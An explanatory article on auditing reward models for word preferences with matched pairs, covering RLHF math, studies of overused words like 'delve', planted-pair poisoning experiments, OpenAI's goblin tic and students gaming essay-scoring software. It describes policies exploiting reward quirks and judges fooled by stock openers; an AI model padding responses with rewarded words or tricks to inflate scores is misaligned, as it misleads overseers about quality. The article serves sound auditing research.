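# Auditing reward models for lexical preferences with matched counterfactual pairs

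## Reward models and their preferences for words

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how good the response is. Companies use reward models to train chatbots. The language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Quirks in the scores can therefore become habits of the chatbot. Some of these quirks concern single words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a surge in mentions of goblins by the company's models partly to a reward that favoured metaphors containing creatures.

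A lexical audit checks whether the reward model itself prefers particular words, ideally before a policy learns to exploit those preferences. The auditor uses the reward model to score two responses to the same prompt that differ only in the wording under test, then subtracts one score from the other. The calculation is simple, but the result is easy to misinterpret. Many of the same difficulties arose earlier outside AI, when computers began grading school essays and when test publishers began checking exam questions for unfairness to particular groups.

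### From choices to scores

Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Most people can still tell which of two answers is better, and Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a core reason the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. So developers collect *preference data*, in which each record holds a prompt, two responses and the judge's choice between them. The judge may be a paid annotator, another AI model, or an ordinary chatbot user who was shown two replies side by side. In some interfaces, judges also rate how much better the winner is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers often keep only the win or loss.

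"Chosen" means only that an annotator preferred a response to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. If the data record only which response won, an annotator who picked response A for its accuracy and one who picked it for its friendly last line produce the same record.

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each response gets a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends on the gap between the two scores:

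P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 0.25 gives 1 / (1 + 0.779) = 0.562, a 56% preference for the higher-scoring response. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Since the formula uses only differences, adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 1.85 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

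Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, swapping its output layer for one that yields a single number. They then work through the preference data and adjust the model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen response already leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 and the push to widen the gap is slight. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13 and the push is about seven times as strong. Anything in the text that helps to tell chosen responses from rejected ones will lower the loss, whether it is a correct fact or a turn of phrase, and the loss does not separate differences in quality from other differences. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, point out that preference pairs mix real differences in quality with differences in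 length, formatting, verbosity and template-like expressions.

Then comes the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the whole procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, as a three-part system: collect preferences, train a reward model, and improve the policy against that model without letting it drift too far. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, write the last part as a quantity to maximise, which in simplified notation is:

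average of r(prompt, response) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The first term pays for high scores. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output has moved from that of a reference policy, usually the same model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty helps to keep the policy in the region of text where the scores still mean something. It takes no account of what the drift is for, though. A move towards better answers and a move towards a pet phrase cost the same if they lie equally far from the reference. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on the preference pairs directly. They leave no separate scorer to audit, although the trained policy implies one.)

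### What the score stands for

The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a test's *construct* as the concept or characteristic that the test is meant to measure.

A thermometer reading, for example, reflects both the air temperature and whatever else acts on the instrument. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) writes such a reading as x = wτ + ε, where τ is the construct (here, air temperature), w is a weight and ε is the error. Much of the error is random and averages out over many readings. But a thermometer hung in direct sun will read high every bright afternoon, and averaging won't correct this because the error has a consistent cause and direction.

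The construct a reward model is meant to measure is something like helpfulness, which nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring what Matters* that tests of "intelligence" in language models are likewise proxies, and that a test's value depends on how good a proxy it is. The NCME uses the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for variation in scores that comes from extraneous factors and distorts what the scores mean. Sun on a thermometer causes this kind of variation, and so does a stock phrase that raises a response's score without making the response more helpful. The thermometer analogy makes helpfulness seem somewhat better defined than it is. Physicists agree on what temperature is, but reasonable people disagree about whether a friendly sign-off is part of being helpful.

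### Lexical preference and lexical bias

A reward model has a *lexical preference* when a word or phrase systematically changes its scores while the rest of the response stays fixed. "Preference" here means only that one version scores higher. The term is neutral because many lexical preferences are correct. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Changing an opening "Golden" to "Bright" breaks this instruction, so the score should fall.

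A *lexical bias* is a lexical preference that a stated reference standard does not justify. The standard could be the majority verdict of human judges, the view of an expert panel, or a rule that wording should make no difference. Without a stated standard, finding that a phrase adds 0.25 measures a preference but does not show that it is a bias. Published usage varies. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, reserve "bias" for preferences that are consistent and undesirable, which is close to the sense here. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures the "quantity" of a bias in a text by counting the feature itself: characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, double asterisks for bold type, and exclamation marks.

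Those counts also show how hard it is to change an answer's words without changing anything else. Adding "Hope this helps!" on a new line at the end of an answer raises three of the four. If a reward model scores the longer version higher, it may be responding to the phrase, or it may favour any longer answer, or any answer with an extra paragraph or an exclamation mark. Preferences about length and layout are real and often strong, but they call for different remedies, and an auditor who mistakes one for a lexical preference will suppress the wrong thing.

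A preference for tone is hard to separate from a preference for particular words, because tone depends largely on word choice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates sycophancy with a plain sentence about exercise, rewritten to open by telling the user how right they are to ask. The rewrite is warmer and longer, and most of its words are new, so a higher score may not be due to any particular word. Paraphrasing is a rough way to tell the two preferences apart. A preference for warmth should remain when "Hope this helps!" is changed to "Good luck with it!", while a preference for the phrase itself should disappear. Real cases probably involve some of both.

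### A matched pair

Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Here are two responses, with invented scores:

| Version | Response | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the phrase | Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | 1.60 |
| With the phrase | Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. Hope this helps! | 1.85 |

This is a *matched pair*, short for matched counterfactual pair, because each version shows what the other would have been with the tested wording added or removed. The *score difference* is the score with the phrase minus the score without it, here 0.25. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that a judge would pick the version with the phrase 56% of the time.

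The two texts are otherwise identical, so the addition caused the rise in score for this prompt and this answer. The rise cannot be random variation, because a reward model of this kind gives the same text the same score every time.

We can conclude little else from this pair. The three added words came with an exclamation mark and made the answer longer, and one pair cannot show which of these changes raised the score. The same closing might lower the score on a question about a bereavement. A difference of 0.25 is large if the particular reward model's scores for ordinary answers to the egg question differ by half a point, but trivial if they differ by ten. The pair also cannot show whether the preference is a mistake, since most people may like the friendlier version.

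The 56% is a prediction by the reward model, not a measured rate of human choices. It also differs from the *skew*, which is the share of matched pairs in which the reward model gives the version with the tested feature a higher score. If the phrase added exactly 0.25 to the score in each of 500 pairs, the skew would be 100%, because the version with the phrase would always score higher, but the formula would still give only 56% for each pair. Audits use many pairs and report averages, shares or both.

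Even a consistent preference may have no effect on the trained policy. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn some of its reward model's biases, because the text that would trigger them is too different from anything the reference policy writes. This is unlikely to apply to a common closing phrase, since a chatbot will occasionally write one without being rewarded for it.

Comparing the average scores of unedited responses with and without a phrase does not isolate the phrase's effect. Responses ending in "Hope this helps!" may also be longer, chattier or more often about computer code, and the comparison cannot separate these differences from the phrase itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues build matched pairs for this reason. A sample of unedited responses may also contain hardly any examples of a rare phrase. Counting phrases in the preference data is not enough either. As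 Liu and colleagues argue, a surface difference between chosen and rejected responses is harmless if the reward model's preference stays the same when the difference is removed, so the auditor has to test the model as well as its data.

### Why held-out accuracy can look fine

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs. They set aside part of the preference data, train on the rest, and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response that the judge chose. This check is sensible, but a reward model can pass it and still have a lexical preference.

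Held-out accuracy may not reveal a reward model's preference for a stock phrase, partly because the preference changes few rankings. For example, a held-out set of 2,000 pairs might contain 40 in which exactly one response ends with the phrase. A bonus of 0.25 for the phrase can change the ranking only where the other response would otherwise have led by less than 0.25. If that happens in four of the 40 pairs and all four changes are errors, accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from sampling variation. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores. If the phrase widens a lead from 1 to 1.25, accuracy doesn't change, but a policy in training still gets the extra 0.25.

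The held-out pairs also come from the same source as the training pairs. If annotators happened to choose responses with the phrase slightly more often, both sets will contain that bias, and relying on the phrase will raise measured accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a program learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The moons are smaller and tend to sit in different places from the stars. The program could therefore sort the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position, and test pictures drawn in the same way cannot reveal which rule it has learned. Pictures with the sizes shuffled would show whether it counts pixels. A matched pair tests for reliance on a phrase in the same way, by varying the phrase while keeping the quality of the answer constant.

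Ye and colleagues formalize the risk that a reward model relying on a shortcut will rank pairs far less accurately once the shortcut no longer correlates with the chosen response. Policy training can break that correlation. In 40 of the 2,000 held-out pairs, only one of the two responses contained the phrase, and those responses may have been somewhat better. A policy that earns a quarter of a point for the phrase can add it to every answer, including the bad ones.

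## How a preference for a word arises and spreads to the policy

If a reward model adds a quarter of a point for "Hope this helps!", the preference most likely came from the people whose choices it was trained on. Researchers have tested this idea most directly on "delve" and other words that chatbots overuse in scientific prose.

### Do raters prefer the words?

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. This excluded words like "omicron". They kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did when it rewrote abstracts from 2020. The final list has 21 words, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses".

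They then had ChatGPT write two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the listed words and one with none, and asked 201 people in India which they preferred. After exclusions, they had 607 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants chose the version without the words slightly more often, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.174). In the half of the pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants favored the version without the listed words by about eight percentage points (p = 0.023). In the other half, they favored the version with the words by less than two points, which is indistinguishable from no preference. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also fault their own materials, because forcing "surpasses" into an abstract of a paper that makes no such comparison makes the abstract worse.

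In the follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) found overused words by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 instead of choosing the words in advance. One version was from before the training that turns the model into a chatbot, and the other was from after it. Both continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version has had instruction and safety training as well as preference training, so raters may not account for the whole increase. Next, Juzek and Ward had the chatbot version write 500 abstracts for each of 50 papers and discarded any that contained any of the 21 words from the first study. For each paper, they compared the abstract that used the newly found words most with the one that used them least, and they kept the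 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The two groups of abstracts averaged 105 and 104 words.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people for this study, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded 187 of them, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants favoured the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of their 4,039 ratings.

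The 52.4% result is statistically significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test treats the ratings as independent, and each participant gave up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its very large test statistic (z = 33.2) comes from comparing 52.4% with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only one and a half standard errors above an even split. The evidence is therefore suggestive, but much weaker than the chi-square test implies. The paired abstracts were also separate pieces of writing, which could differ in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. Where the richer version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs.

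Even at face value, the preference is slight. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1 for several words together.

No one yet knows why raters might have such a preference. Juzek and Ward think that people hurrying through unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. A popular alternative explanation is that "delve" is ordinary in the English of countries where companies hire raters, such as Nigeria. In their first study, Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of texts from different varieties of English, but the collection has only about a million words for most varieties.

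Raters can also create a preference for a word they never noticed. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on two sets of human choices, one of which, PRISM, contains responses from 21 chatbots. The reward model is not given the name of the chatbot that wrote a response, yet the chatbot's identity was the strongest predictor of how well the model handled a pair, so it must have learned the chatbots' styles. When a rater had preferred a response from a chatbot that usually loses, the reward models did much worse on the pair unless they had seen it in training. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test single words, but a popular chatbot's pet phrase is part of its style, and a reward model could easily learn to score the phrase highly because the chatbot is popular.

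### What the reward model inherits

Some preferences may not come from raters at all. A reward model starts out as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's biases after preference training. They gave ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, 54 variations of one question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40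 to 0.43). The original Llama and Gemma models differ in the same way in the probabilities they assign to these words.

The ten models came from different developers, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed for about the first third of training but never closed. In other runs, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs, so that number isn't a general threshold.

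"Freedom" and "love" mean different things, so this result about one-word answers is evidence about values more than about wording. Nobody has yet shown that a reward model inherits a preference for "delve" in the middle of a paragraph. Still, the result makes it risky to infer a reward model's preferences from its preference data alone, because two teams could train on the same pairs and end up with reward models that favour different words.

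### How little skewed data it takes

The clearest controlled experiment on skewed data concerns formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example with bold type (or, in a parallel experiment, with lists) from a set of preference data. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in that feature, with the response containing it marked as preferred. They trained a reward model on each mixture and measured its skew on 200 matched pairs.

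| Planted pairs, relative to the base data | Skew towards bold | Skew towards lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested alone | 79.5% |

With 200 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to seven points either way, so the first step for bold may be noise, but the rise to 88% is not. The full data had 71,600 pairs before the removals, so 0.70% of them is at most about 500 pairs.

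The planted pairs were unusually effective training data. Bold was the only difference between the two responses, so the reward model could lower its loss on those pairs only by rewarding bold, and no other pair in the data contained bold to counteract this. In ordinary preference data, a favoured word wins some comparisons and loses others, and the responses differ in hundreds of other ways. A natural skew of 0.70% would therefore presumably have less effect. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can acquire a strong preference for a rare feature from a very small share of the data, and most words are rare features.

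Zhang and colleagues also tested affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are five countries", which are closer to stock phrases. They removed these openings from 200 responses and asked several existing scorers to compare the versions. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the version with the opening 89% of the time, counting a tie as half, while the reward model ArmoRM preferred it 28.5% of the time. Whether a phrase raises or lowers the score evidently depends on the scorer. In an extreme case, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that generative reward models, which are language models that write a verdict, can accept a near-empty opener such as "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

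### How training multiplies a small bonus

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy. The objective of policy training, average reward minus the KL penalty, is then to maximise

sum over y of π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

This has an exact solution. Define a new policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

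where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the first expression, π_ref cancels and what remains is

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best possible policy. It can produce the same responses as the reference policy, with each response's probability reweighted by exp(r/β).

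Suppose that a word adds δ to the reward of any response that contains it, and that under the reference policy the word is otherwise unrelated to reward. The reweighting then gives responses with the word an extra factor of exp(δ/β), and otherwise affects responses with and without the word equally. It therefore multiplies the odds of seeing the word (the probability of seeing it divided by the probability of not seeing it) by exp(δ/β).

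With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the factor is exp(2), or 7.39. For a word that appears in 0.5% of responses, the starting odds are 0.005/0.995 = 0.00503, the new odds are 0.0371, and the new rate is 0.0371/1.0371, or about 3.6%. A reward model would learn a difference of roughly 0.1 from raters who split 52.4 to 47.6, so a preference too faint for most raters to notice in themselves can make the word about seven times as common.

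The result is very sensitive to β, because only the ratio δ/β matters. Here is the final rate for the same starting rate of 0.5%:

| Bonus for the word (δ) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 5.8% | 43% | over 99.9% |

Values as low as 0.01 are used in practice; Zhang and colleagues started one of their training runs there. Policies don't usually end up with a word in 99% of their answers, because developers stop training long before it reaches the ideal solution. The formula gives the direction and eventual strength of the pull, but how far a policy moves in that direction depends on the length and method of training. A word that the reference policy would never write stays at zero probability whatever its bonus, because the formula only reweights responses the reference policy can already produce.

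### Words that spread without a bonus

The assumption that the word is otherwise unrelated to reward is almost never true. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens without it. Their subject is agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the algebra applies to any trait that a response either has or lacks. (They write β for the inverse of the weight used here.) For a word, their result implies that the odds multiply by

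average of exp(r/β) over responses with the word ÷ average of exp(r/β) over responses without it

where both averages are over the reference policy's own responses. If the word is unrelated to everything else that affects reward, this reduces to exp(δ/β). Otherwise the ratio also includes whatever tends to come with the word.

For example, suppose that half of a policy's answers are thorough and half are brief, and that the reward model scores thorough answers 0.2 higher. Suppose also that adding or deleting the word "nuanced" does not change an answer's score, and that the word appears in 0.9% of the thorough answers and 0.1% of the brief ones, or 0.5% overall. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a thorough answer by exp(4), about 55, so thorough answers come to make up 98% of the output. The share of answers containing "nuanced" nearly doubles, to 0.89%, only because thorough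 answers have become more common.

There is a limit to how common a word can become by spreading in this way. In the example it can't exceed 0.9%, its rate among thorough answers, whereas a word with its own bonus can keep growing more common. The limit may be high, though, if some well-rewarded kind of answer nearly always contains the word. A word with its own bonus may also stay rare because it mostly appears in answers that score badly for other reasons.

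Shapira and colleagues show that when the KL penalty is strong, comparing the average reward of responses with and without a trait is enough to tell whether the trait will become more common. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores. A few very high-scoring answers that contain a word can then make the word more common, even if answers with it score lower on average. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of such an increase depends on the full range of responses and that developers must measure it.

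*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the reward model usually scores a response once, at the end, while the KL penalty applies word by word. A high score for a clear explanation therefore also tends to reinforce any stock phrases in it.

### From a biased scorer to a biased policy

Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy, starting from a version of Llama 3 that had not yet had preference training. The reward model's training data included planted pairs for bold (0.70%) and lists (1.40%). Before training, 0.37% of the policy's responses contained bold and 27% contained lists. They tried three methods. In offline direct preference optimisation, the starting policy writes five responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on those pairs. The iterative version repeats this with fresh responses from the updated policy. PPO, a standard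 reinforcement learning algorithm, also uses the reward model to score fresh responses throughout training.

| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline preference optimisation | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative preference optimisation | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The gap between offline and iterative training makes sense because bold text is rare at first. If 0.37% of responses contain it, fewer than one in fifty sets of five responses would include any, so offline training has few chances to reward it. In iterative training, once the first round has made bold more common, the next round has many more chances to reward it.

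The planted pairs don't account for all of the rise. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues list a policy that another team trained from the same starting model with a different reward model and no planted pairs, and 41.5% of its responses contained bold. In a separate test with a different starting policy, even the reward model without planted pairs increased both bold and lists. Ordinary preference data seem able to produce the habit on their own.

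### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a rewarded word spreading in a commercial system is "goblin" in OpenAI's models. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and staff did not pursue the matter for some months.

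The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy was instructed to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which made the word nearly 80 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The instructions explain some of this, since a model that has to be playful will use odd metaphors. But mentions were increasing from one model to the next, and OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

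The company used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses that its models had written during reinforcement learning. Within each task, it compared the rewards for responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for responses that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage would be the same whether the typical advantage was a hundredth of a point or two points, so it can't be used to estimate δ in the formula above.

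Nobody edited the responses either. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks attract both goblins and high rewards. But a response with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness, so the extra reward may have come from the word or from the style that accompanied it. This distinction hardly matters for predicting whether goblins would spread, because the policy responds to the combination, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to fix. Deleting the goblins from those same responses and scoring them again would have helped to tell the two apart.

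OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature mentions rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The formula cannot explain this, because in the ideal solution each prompt has its own best policy, and a reward on some prompts does not affect the others. In practice, a single network generates all the responses, and changes that make it more likely to produce "goblin" in one setting carry over to others.

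OpenAI also describes a loop that can entrench such a habit. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common in the model's responses. Developers then reuse some of those responses in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example text, and the model becomes even more likely to use the word. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", which OpenAI classed as related tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

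OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered creature words out of training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy's retirement. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the model's prompt in Codex.

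## How word choice fooled automated essay scoring

Before any company trained a chatbot against a reward model, students were writing essays for computer programs that had also learned to score from human judgements. Coaching schools and online forums helped students work out what the programs rewarded. Test researchers call such tricks *construct-irrelevant response strategies*, meaning ways of answering that may raise a score without showing more of the ability being tested. One of them is adding impressive words to an essay. To measure how well these tricks work, Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for applicants to graduate school, came to use a method very close to scoring matched pairs.

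### How e-rater scores an essay

ETS has used a program called e-rater since 1999. Programs of this kind learn from a sample of essays that human readers have already scored. The software measures various features of each essay, and a regression finds the weights that come closest to reproducing the human scores:

predicted score = w₀ + w₁ · feature₁ + w₂ · feature₂ + …

Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, describe the second version of e-rater, which counts errors in grammar, usage and mechanics and checks for faults of style, such as repetitive wording, and for expected parts, such as a thesis and a conclusion. Several features concern vocabulary. One reflects how rare the essay's words are and another their average length, as Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*. Two more compare the essay's words with those in high- and low-scoring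 essays on the same topic.

None of this requires the program to understand the essay. Ellis Page, who started the field, acknowledged in 1966 that a computer could not tell whether a writer had chosen the right word. He wrote that it could instead count the words that were not on a list of common ones, and that students with better diction would probably use more of these uncommon words. Perelman, who used to direct writing programmes at MIT, compares this to judging how well read people are by the books on their walls. The guess is usually right, but people can buy books without reading them.

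E-rater and reward models both use whatever predicts human judgements, but e-rater weights a short list of features that people chose, while a reward model learns its own.

### Agreement on honest essays

The usual evidence for essay-scoring programs was their agreement with human readers. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, summarise a study in which about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays. On a six-point scale, e-rater came within one point of human readers 93% of the time, while two human readers came within one point of each other 99% of the time. In a later study of GRE essays that argue for a position on an issue, one human reader's scores correlated more strongly with e-rater's (0.79 to 0.80) than with a second human reader's (0.74).

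Attali and Burstein, who worked for ETS, did not think that agreement with human readers was enough to make a scoring program valid. They point out that a program that looked only at an essay's length could agree with readers almost as well as the readers agree with each other. Length predicts scores because students who write well in a timed test also tend to write more. Rare words presumably predict scores for a similar reason. These correlations hold among students who are simply trying to write a good essay, and those students wrote nearly all the essays in the agreement studies. But a student who knows what the program measures can add length and rare words without having the skill that usually accompanies them.

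One standard objection to automated scoring was that it might work only on essays written in good faith. As of 2006, Attali and Burstein knew of only one published study that had tested this objection directly.

### Stumping e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people with expertise in writing and language to trick e-rater. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. Participants received a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it looked for. For each of two essay topics, the researchers asked them to write one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower, and to explain why.

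Two trained readers scored each essay using the normal GRE criteria, and the study treated their average as the score the essay deserved. The readers knew the study's general purpose but not what each writer was attempting. Otherwise, they might have marked an essay down because they knew it was a trick.

By Wendler and Bridgeman's account, the study collected 63 essays. The human readers still mostly agreed with each other about them, but e-rater agreed with the readers much less often than it did on honest essays:

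| Scores within one point of each other | Honest essays | Essays meant to trick e-rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater and a human reader | 93% | 65% |

The correlation between the two readers was 0.82, while e-rater's correlations with them were 0.42 and 0.37.

Raising a score was easier than lowering it. Of the 30 essays that their writers expected e-rater to overrate, it overrated 26, eight by two points or more. Of the 24 that their writers expected it to underrate, it underrated only ten. The first figure overstates the writers' success a little. Six of the 26 differences were only half a point, and the version of e-rater then in use gave fewer very high and very low scores than human readers did, so it would probably have overrated many bad essays that contained no trick. The gaps of two or more points are much harder to explain this way.

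The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another that worked was to repeat one paragraph while rewording the first sentence, replacing a few key words and reordering the other sentences. Other writers rambled or argued badly but used complex sentences and words relevant to the topic. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, reports that e-rater gave a 6, and the readers very low scores, to some essays that used key phrases from the question but merely agreed with the passage they were supposed to analyse. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, also credit the study with showing that stock phrases such as "in the final analysis" had an outsized effect.

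The study showed that e-rater could make serious scoring errors, but it is hard to tell how much of any essay's excess score came from its words. A rambling essay full of relevant vocabulary and elaborate sentences differs from an honest essay in many ways at once, and the study had no plainer version of the same essay for comparison. A developer who wanted to know which feature to fix needed a more controlled test.

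### Measuring score lift

*Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), a patent by ETS researchers, describes such a test. They filed it in March 2014, after a provisional application a year earlier. They edit real essays by computer instead of asking people to write deceptive ones.

The procedure starts with a set of ordinary responses to one question, which the program scores. The computer then makes the same kind of edit to every response. It might repeat the whole text, insert words from the question, insert words from a list of academic vocabulary, or replace words with synonyms that are longer or rarer. The program scores the edited responses, and the researchers calculate the average change, which they call the *score lift*. For N responses R₁ to R_N and an edit T:

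score lift = (1/N) · sum over i of [score(T(Rᵢ)) − score(Rᵢ)]

Each essay and its edited version form a matched pair, and the lift is the average change in score from original to edited version across all pairs. If four essays score 3, 4, 4 and 5 before the edit and 3, 5, 4 and 5 after it, the lift is 0.25.

The next step is to vary the amount of each trick and to combine tricks. A program might ignore five added words but reward 30, or reward one repetition and penalise three. Two tricks together may also gain more or less than the sum of their separate gains. In their example, Higgins and colleagues repeated the response zero, one or two extra times, added 0, 15 or 30 words from the question, and added 0, 5, 15, 20, 25 or 30 academic words. This makes 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 versions of each response, including the original.

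With more edits, there are soon too many combinations to test, so the patent suggests standard search methods that try only the promising ones. For example, if four copies of a response score lower than three, the computer can skip five, six and seven copies. This saves time but assumes that the lift will not rise again with more copies. The search ends with the combination that has the largest lift. That lift will tend to be somewhat overestimated, because the highest-scoring of many combinations has usually benefited from chance in the sample of responses. Testing the combination on fresh responses would correct for this.

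Higgins and colleagues tried the method on three scoring programs, JZ, LT and XC, with ten questions. On four of the questions, the best combination raised JZ's scores by more than one point on average. Repetition alone can't explain most of that increase. Repeating a response two extra times raised JZ's scores by only 0.18 points on average, and the other two programs were less susceptible. Adding random words from the question raised scores from all three programs, and JZ's again rose most. The patent charts repetition and question words separately but shows academic words only as part of the best combinations, so it doesn't show the effect of academic words alone.

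Higgins and Heilman (2014) tried the same three tricks on three open-source programs for scoring short answers. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that some of the programs were much more susceptible than others, and that nobody could have predicted this from their design alone. The same caution applies to reward models, whose developers know even less about which features the models use.

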